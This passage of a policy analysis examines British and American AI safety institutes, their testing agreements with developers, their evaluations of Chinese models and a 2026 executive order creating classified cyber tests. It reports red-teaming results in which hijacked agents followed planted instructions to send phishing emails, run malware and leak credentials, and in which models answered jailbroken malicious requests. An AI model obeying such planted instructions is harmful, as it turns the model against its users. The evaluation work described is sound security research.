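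In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed PauseAI's open letter to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had promised to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how governments were involved. It had labelled the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but the signatories rejected this excuse because the public could already use the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute, but only after the March release.

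There is little evidence that the institute's new name discouraged Google from sharing the model before release, although the release came less than six weeks after Kyle renamed the institute. Google was also late with its own safety report, which looks more like the result of a hurried launch than of a quarrel with the institute, and it did eventually share the model. Early access had been unreliable under the old name too.

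By the end of 2025 the institute was apparently getting Google's models early again. In a January 2026 question recorded by Parallel Parliament, an MP assumed that Google had supplied Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary" on the models being tested.

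By then Google had expanded its work with the institute from testing to joint research. Under a memorandum announced on 11 December 2025, Google would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports. Isaac and Larter list three research subjects: how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how a model can follow instructions correctly and still harm its user's wellbeing, and how AI might affect the labour market. The last two have little to do with national security, so Google's cooperation extended beyond weapons and crime even after the institute was renamed.

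Google also had commercial reasons to cooperate. In the wider memorandum that promised the institute priority access, DSIT and Google agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. Google would also try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The parliamentarians' criticism may also have encouraged Google to repair its record, though it did not give that as a reason.

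### Why the companies signed in May

Microsoft's explanation is the best evidence that the security framing made companies more willing to sign. Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It argued that testing for national security risks has to involve governments because they have expertise that companies lack. With CAISI, it would develop shared methods and datasets for testing how AI systems fail or could be misused. It also expected to use what it learned to make its products more secure, which is easier to justify to shareholders than submitting to oversight.

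But Microsoft's agreement with the UK institute also covers how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, a subject well outside national security. Governments already had most of their security expertise before the institutes were renamed. CAISI had also been working under its new remit for eleven months when the three companies signed, so the remit alone does not explain why they signed in May 2026.

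A better explanation is that a voluntary agreement gave the companies a chance to show that compulsory review was unnecessary. Anthropic had held back the full release of Mythos, a model that found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web. The day before NIST's announcement, news broke that the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models, prompted by Mythos. The companies had presumably started negotiating before that report appeared, but they may well have known about the debate. The software industry's response also fits this explanation. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised CAISI as the right place for work with companies "on a voluntary basis".

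The companies may also have preferred CAISI to the alternatives. The Next Web reports that ONCD proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that putting the tests inside the intelligence agencies would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation. Their prediction is somewhat less convincing because they were defending their own department's role, and because the three companies had accepted classified tests and evaluators from other agencies. But the companies did so through a civilian agency, which is consistent with the officials' view that developers care who is in charge.

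The companies apparently had some choice about signing, since Meta, another large company, was not among the developers that NIST named. Signing also did not guarantee good relations with the government. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, a testing partner since 2024, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. But the dispute showed other developers how damaging a conflict with Washington could be.

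Pressure over Mythos explains the timing of the joint announcement better than it explains Google's decision to sign. Google had tested models with the UK institute since 2023 and agreed to closer research in December 2025, about four months before Mythos caused alarm in Washington. Its agreement with CAISI extended its British arrangement to the US. A month later, an executive order gave intelligence and cyber security officials a larger role in the American tests.

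## The US institute's tests of Chinese models and the question of impartiality

CAISI has published little about the American models that developers give it to test, but since September 2025 it has published several reports on Chinese models. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Lutnick had asked CAISI to assess adversaries' systems, and President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

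The US institute, which had been instructed to help American companies, was now evaluating models from their Chinese rivals. Its measurements mostly agree with those of other testers. But several of its choices about what to compare favoured American models, and the Commerce Department overstated the first report's findings.

### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, which is open-weight like the DeepSeek models. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

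The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. On general knowledge, the models scored nearly the same. In results NIST published that December, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and V3.1 scored 40%. On a broad knowledge test, Opus 4 scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%.

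CAISI compared what a user would pay for similar performance, not the price per unit of text. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.

In the hijacking tests, AI agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak to make overtly malicious requests, R1-0528 answered 94% of them and the American models answered 8%.

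In its last test, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many such answers as the American models. According to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, other US officials, at the State and Commerce Departments, had already been putting standard lists of questions to Chinese models in two languages and scoring the answers.

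### What Lutnick made of it

Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk reports that the institute called the results preliminary and said that including a model did not mean endorsing it.

"Trailing far behind" fits the hacking scores but not the knowledge scores. Lutnick also warned against "foreign" AI based on tests of a single Chinese company, which provide no evidence about models from France or South Korea. NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but it also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

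Republicans in Congress later gave a less triumphant account. According to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Chinese models have spread in the US because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and are easy to customise. The report also says that America has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want. Lutnick's statement of a year earlier would therefore have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model in 2026, though the report does not refute his claims, because the models had improved in the meantime.

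### The later reports

CAISI's next report, in December 2025, was on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI also reported that few people were using the model. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that R1 had in the same period.

In May 2026 CAISI judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, it used a method from exam marking that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ converts the difference into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the results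 of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the resulting scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were roughly 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

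NIST contrasted this with DeepSeek's own data, which put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. But this makes DeepSeek look more boastful than it was. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek concedes a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, and that other estimates put the American lead at around seven months.

CAISI published two more reports in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Beijing company's model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

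The other report was the US and UK institutes' joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes called the results preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

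Estimates like these go out of date within months. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026).

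### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can download these Chinese models and rerun the public benchmarks. CAISI itself first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up V4 Pro correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5–10% lower, so a tester trying to make a Chinese model look bad would have left it out.

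Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, which Hartford calls "advocacy research" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes open models with their restrictions removed and has a stake in the argument, but the choice of benchmark clearly affects the result. V4 Pro was seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known public software test and 34 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private software test.

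CAISI says it keeps some tests private because developers can tune a model to public ones or accidentally train it on the answers. It also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. A test that the government did not build provides better evidence of impartiality. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5, almost the same gap as on PortBench. This makes it unlikely that CAISI's private tests simply favour American models.

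The Kimi K3 report has a different problem, which is that readers can rerun its tests on the Chinese model but not on the American ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models that the institutes did not name. The UK institute put its name to the same report, so the omission was not simply CAISI protecting American companies. The GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier had named the American models and given their scores.

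### Which American model?

The four American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek included an open one, gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong to complain that it made no comparison with other open models. NIST's headline, however, compared DeepSeek with the best American model on each benchmark. In NIST's December table, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests. It also beat Opus 4 on three, in science and mathematics. The headline was accurate for someone who wanted the best model at any price, but it was of little use to a company that needed to run a model on its own machines.

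The cost results depended even more on which American model CAISI used for comparison. Its 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more was based only on a comparison with GPT-5-mini. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI acknowledged the limits of comparing V3.1 with a smaller model. In 2026 it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar enough in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

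The UK institute compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4 Pro ($12.50 per task versus $0.28). Both institutes' comparisons are legitimate. Like a careful buyer, CAISI looks for the cheapest American model that is good enough. But its rule means that Chinese models never get credit for being cheaper than expensive American ones.

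### Safeguards on, safeguards off

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured some American models' abilities with the developers' filters switched off, and their resistance to misuse with the filters on, as customers get them. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but together they show the models at their most capable and their most protected, a combination no ordinary customer can get. The effect is probably largest in hacking, where the filters block the most.

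CAISI tested the Chinese models without any added filters, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights itself in the 2025 tests. A Chinese company's own app may be better or worse protected than the models CAISI tested. CAISI acknowledged in the GLM-5.2 report that tests through the companies' own services might give different results, especially on security.

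This bears on Hartford's best-known complaint, that NIST blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and its downloadable weights, which do not send data. He is right that these are separate risks, and that NIST reported no evidence of backdoors or spying. But running a model locally does not remove the danger CAISI measured, because an agent on a company's own computer can still send out the company's passwords if it follows an instruction hidden in an email.

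The jailbreak test measured resistance to one common technique, so its result doesn't show how well the models would resist a skilled attacker. American models were much harder to misuse casually, but CAISI's staff knew from their own work with Anthropic that experts could get past the protections.

Axios quotes a supporter of the DeepSeek report, who said it confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models are easier to subvert. That was true of DeepSeek, but CAISI's later work showed that not every Chinese model is as easy to subvert. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

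### A political test with one answer key

Hartford's strongest point is that nobody tested American models for American bias. CAISI put the same questions to American models, and in the Kimi K2 Thinking report it scored GPT-5 in four languages. But it checked the answers only for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so a model that repeated misleading claims by the US government would not have scored worse for it.

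The finding about Chinese models is still sound. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% in English. CEIAS, a European research institute, found the same language effect in its own experiment. It reported that Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, even when the question was about another country, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

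How a model is hosted can also change this result. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the other models, but those of the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. According to the paper, most of the comparison models were Western, and others might have given a different result.

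American models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. CAISI's results support the claim that the Chinese models it tested repeat the party line more often than American ones, but they don't show that American models are politically neutral, because CAISI did not test for that.

### The UK institute's numbers

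The best available check on CAISI comes from UK AISI, a government tester that has no instruction to promote American AI. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The UK institute used 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and allowed five attempts at each. It also used simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One of these network tests was the 32-step attack that the institutes later gave Kimi K3.

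| Model | CAISI's closest match | UK institute, short hacking tasks | UK institute, 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, 8 months older (all subjects) | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, 6 months older (all subjects); Opus 4.6, 4 months older (hacking) | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |

The two institutes agreed where they measured the same thing. Both rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. They appear to disagree about V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind and the UK institute put five months behind on short tasks.

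Differences in method could explain that difference without any bias. CAISI's figure covers five subjects, including abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, while the UK institute tested only hacking. The UK institute also allowed several attempts at each task, and the two institutes set different limits on how much text a model could process. V4 Pro did worse on the UK institute's long network attack, scoring below a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even then. That result is close to CAISI's eight-month figure.

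The method of calculation can also affect the estimated gap. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a tester can look for the nearest earlier American model or draw trend lines through many models and measure the distance between the lines. A trend line is less sensitive to one unusual model but can hide a sudden jump. Differences of two or three months between estimates are therefore unsurprising.

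The UK institute is only a partly independent check on CAISI, because the two work together and share testing software, and the UK institute relies on American developers for access to their models. But evaluators outside government have found much the same. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in hacking and biology.

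The two institutes differed more in how they presented their findings. The UK institute warned that nobody can recall open models after release and that their safeguards are easy to remove. It also listed their benefits, including privacy, low cost and use in safety research. It attributed the risk to open weights in general, not to China.

### Ministers, developers and the grading of rivals

Ministers had considerable influence over this work. The White House told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick set the public message about the first one. There is no evidence that either changed a score. CAISI later published results that fitted Lutnick's message badly, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which suggests that its staff could report what they measured. The reports count in CAISI's favour on the narrow question of whether ministers directed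 the results.

CAISI's choice of what to publish counts against its impartiality. Despite the White House's pause on public reports, a Chinese developer could still expect CAISI to publish its model's weaknesses, while an American partner could expect CAISI to keep most of its findings private. Even if every published number is correct, readers see the flaws of Chinese models much more often than those of American ones.

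American developers therefore gained a reason to trust CAISI that others lack. It mostly keeps their results confidential, and when it publishes their scores, it is usually to show how far ahead they are. A European company has less reason for confidence, having heard the minister responsible for CAISI call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But this trust helps American companies less than it seems to. A good result from CAISI will help them convince a customer in Berlin or Delhi that their models are safe only if the customer believes CAISI would also have published a bad one.

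## June to August 2026: an executive order creates classified tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order gave the US government a second way to test models before release. Unlike CAISI's tests, the new ones measure only hacking ability, and they use a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides which models count as powerful enough for special treatment.

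Trump had abruptly declined to sign an earlier draft that would have let developers give the government access up to 90 days before a wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed order allows up to 30 days, about four times the week or so that each institute had for its timed tests of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Section 3, step by step

The tests come from section 3 of the order. It gave three officials 60 days to set them up: the Treasury Secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian cyber defence agency). In the text published by the White House, the process runs as follows:

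1. The three officials develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cyber defence agency and other defence officials.
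3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must cover confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

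Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can skip the process, and the order sets no penalty if they do. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic within two weeks.

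The order counts the window back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release.

### The NSA decides and NIST advises

The second step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, take it to mean the decision about a particular model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director does both. On either reading, the director applies a standard that the NSA helped to write.

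NIST has a smaller role. The three officials must consult its director when they design the benchmark and the terms of access, but NIST is not on the list of people and agencies the NSA's director consults about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI. Two White House officials who reportedly co-manage CAISI are on the list, so CAISI could learn of a decision through them, but the order does not require anyone to tell CAISI.

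The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a "significant institutional choice" to put an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI. The choice has a practical basis, since the NSA knows more than NIST about real cyber-attacks. CAISI leads only on unclassified tests, which it continued after the order.

The order is narrower than CAISI's remit, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Theo Bearman, a researcher Rosen and O'Brien quote, wanted officials to also consider chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and a model's ability to speed up AI research.

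### June and July: the government limits who can use new models

The government started intervening in releases before it had finished the framework. In mid-June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, days after unveiling them. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that officials feared foreign adversaries would use Fable, the public version of Mythos, to attack American companies and infrastructure.

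On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer model, stayed offline until the end of the month. Releasing the more powerful model first makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who would use the models.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, saw no factual basis for the ban. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other public models. But Lutnick told Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Outsiders cannot tell which of them was right without seeing the government's evidence.

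Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. It did this at the government's request, although it had concluded that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI launched the model more widely on 9 July.

The arrangement then appeared to widen. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was choosing which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through the cyber security programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists.

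A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' AI releases, and the White House describes participation as voluntary. CNBC's two anonymous sources disputed that. The denial may be literally true, because choosing a model's first customers is different from approving its release, but the difference matters little to everyone else when a company can sell the model only to approved customers. OpenAI's public account of the GPT-5.6 release supports CNBC's sources, at least for that model.

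### The framework nobody could photograph

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

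Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' September article *Scoop* (2026).

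What is publicly known about the contents comes from people briefed on the meeting. An article from the day itself, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gives these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are exempt, and the framework does not restrict them after release.
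- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the government review the model.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The order's definition relies on a classified threshold for hacking ability. The government may use that threshold to decide what counts as a national security risk, but nobody has confirmed this. Axios reported a much looser definition in September, which one person said amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". People familiar with the process also said companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

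Because open models are exempt, the order doesn't cover most of the Chinese models that CAISI had been testing. American companies with open models might welcome having less to do. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

Nolan also writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. This is the best available evidence of who joined, but it is not a list of members, and attending a briefing does not commit a company to submitting its next model. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the framework was not yet finished.

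The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked the White House to release it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

### One model, from completion to release

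Suppose a developer with a CAISI agreement finishes a closed model that might cross the threshold and decides to follow the process. The table shows who would know what at each stage. The 30-day review is the maximum in the order, and the 13 days between the limited and general releases come from GPT-5.6. The other intervals are invented because the order does not set them.

| Day | Event | What the developer knows | What the US institute knows | What the public knows |
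|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer finishes the model, and its own tests show a big improvement in hacking | Its own scores, but perhaps not the government's threshold | The scores, if the developer shares them | Nothing |
| 5 | The developer asks the government whether the model qualifies | What it submitted | The request, if someone passes it on | Nothing |
| 15 | The NSA's director decides that it does | The decision, and the assessment if officials think that appropriate | The decision, if someone passes it on | Nothing |
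| 16–45 | Officials from several agencies test the model | The terms of access and any findings officials share | Its own results, if it takes part | Nothing, unless the developer announces the review |
| 35 | The developer and the government choose trusted partners | The partners' names | The names, if someone passes them on | Nothing |
| 46 | The partners receive the model | What the partners report back | Whatever the developer or other agencies share | That a limited release has begun, if the developer announces it |
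| 59 | The developer releases the model to everyone | Public reactions and its own monitoring | The public product, plus anything its agreement gives it | The model and whatever the developer puts in the system card |

The institute depends on other people for what it knows at almost every stage. The new process could also finish without the institute, unlike testing under its own agreements.

The public might learn nothing until day 46, and little after that. OpenAI did not name the approved customers when it announced the limited release of GPT-5.6. A reader of the system card on day 59 would see only what the developer was allowed, and chose, to disclose.

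If the testers found on day 30 that the model could break into a power company's control systems, the order would not require the developer to fix the problem or delay the release. Bearman had asked for the framework to include "clear expectations" about how companies should act on such findings, but none of the reported terms covers this. The developer could still release the model on day 46, though it would know that the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

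The order gives the developer no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has misjudged its model. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court against the government, so a company that wants enforceable protection against leaks would need a separate contract.

### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists argues that combining setting and applying the standard leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. If the benchmark contains a bad test, the agency that helped design the benchmark also judges the result. The developer may not know the threshold, which would make it hard for them to point out the error.

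The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres to assess the models as third parties. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts and already have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cyber security. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency.

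The proposal would separate the assessor from both the developer and the official who makes the decision. The Federation notes that the centres do not depend on money from AI companies, so they have no financial interest in the result. But the centres it names already work closely with the agencies behind the benchmark, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The proposal therefore does more to make assessors independent of developers than of security agencies. Using an assessor from outside the Defense Department would help make assessments more independent of those agencies, but few such assessors have the necessary clearances.

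The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money. Time may be the harder problem, since the assessor would have to work within the 30 days. Bearman thinks outside evaluators could save time, because government testers may not keep up with the number of new models. He wanted common rules for giving qualified evaluators access, but they have no apparent role in the order's benchmarking process.

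### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched flaws or attack methods that the NSA uses itself, and publishing it would help criminals. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, as with CAISI's private benchmarks, or to make the model score just below this benchmark's threshold.

These reasons do not justify hiding the whole framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the rules on how to submit a model, who may use it or what happens to confidential information. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In that reply, the official asserted the right to keep the rules private without giving a reason for doing so.

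Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation described the framework as the rulebook for ensuring that companies don't endanger the public, and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The biggest developers, by contrast, had seen the document and commented on a draft.

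### How voluntary is it?

Ropes & Gray's lawyers expect that a voluntary process with many participants could become a standard that companies feel they have to meet. Once its main rivals take part, a developer that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. A customer might ask why the government has not reviewed the developer's model.

Early access for trusted partners adds commercial pressure on developers to take part. If the best corporate customers want to be on the list of partners, a developer outside the process has less to offer them. But the order sets no criteria for joining the list, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a sought-after programme that companies struggled to understand.

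The strongest pressure on companies comes from the government's other powers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". By August every large developer had seen the government act against Anthropic, a company outside those good graces. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how that action affects companies' compliance with the order.

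Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". That description is too strong for open models, which are exempt, and for companies whose models are not advanced enough to qualify. It is close to accurate for the few companies with the most advanced closed models. They can legally refuse a review, but doing so would put their next product at risk.

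### What a developer might now hold back

No developer is publicly known to have refused the government access to a model because of the order. OpenAI made the clearest objection when it limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers, saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". But it was objecting to government control over customers, not to testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models.

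Developers nevertheless have reasons to be more careful about some kinds of access, such as access to early versions of a model. The government has asked for nearly finished models, and a company that submits one may have to limit its own use of it. Axios did not specify whose employees would face restrictions, but Nolan takes the report to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, a developer that uses its newest model to write code would lose some of that help for up to a month, which gives it a reason to submit the model as late as possible.

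A developer could also keep a model for internal use and never submit it. The 30-day window depends on a planned release, so a purely internal model does not fit the process well. O'Brien wanted the NSA to include such models because companies often use their most capable systems internally long before releasing them to the public.

The Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It adds that storing so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract attackers. After June, a developer's lawyers would also worry that a frank internal report about hacking could become evidence for an export ban.

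Another concern is that the government could use a model during the review for more than testing. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff. Bearman wanted the government to use models for cyber defence during the 30 days, as well as test them. Most developers would support defence against hackers, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over uses the company would not allow. The order calls for terms on use, and a developer would want them to allow only testing and agreed defensive work, particularly for a model with reduced safeguards.

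Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, according to Ropes & Gray: giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in their home countries. American developers had a similar problem with foreign testers, because the framework did not make clear whether allied governments could be trusted partners. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

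Anthropic had the most reason to share less after June, but it said it was "pleased" with the partial return of Mythos 5 and would keep working with the government to expand access. The statement is weak evidence of trust, because Fable 5 was still offline and Anthropic needed the government's agreement to bring it back.

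## September and October 2026: new American models are held back from the UK institute

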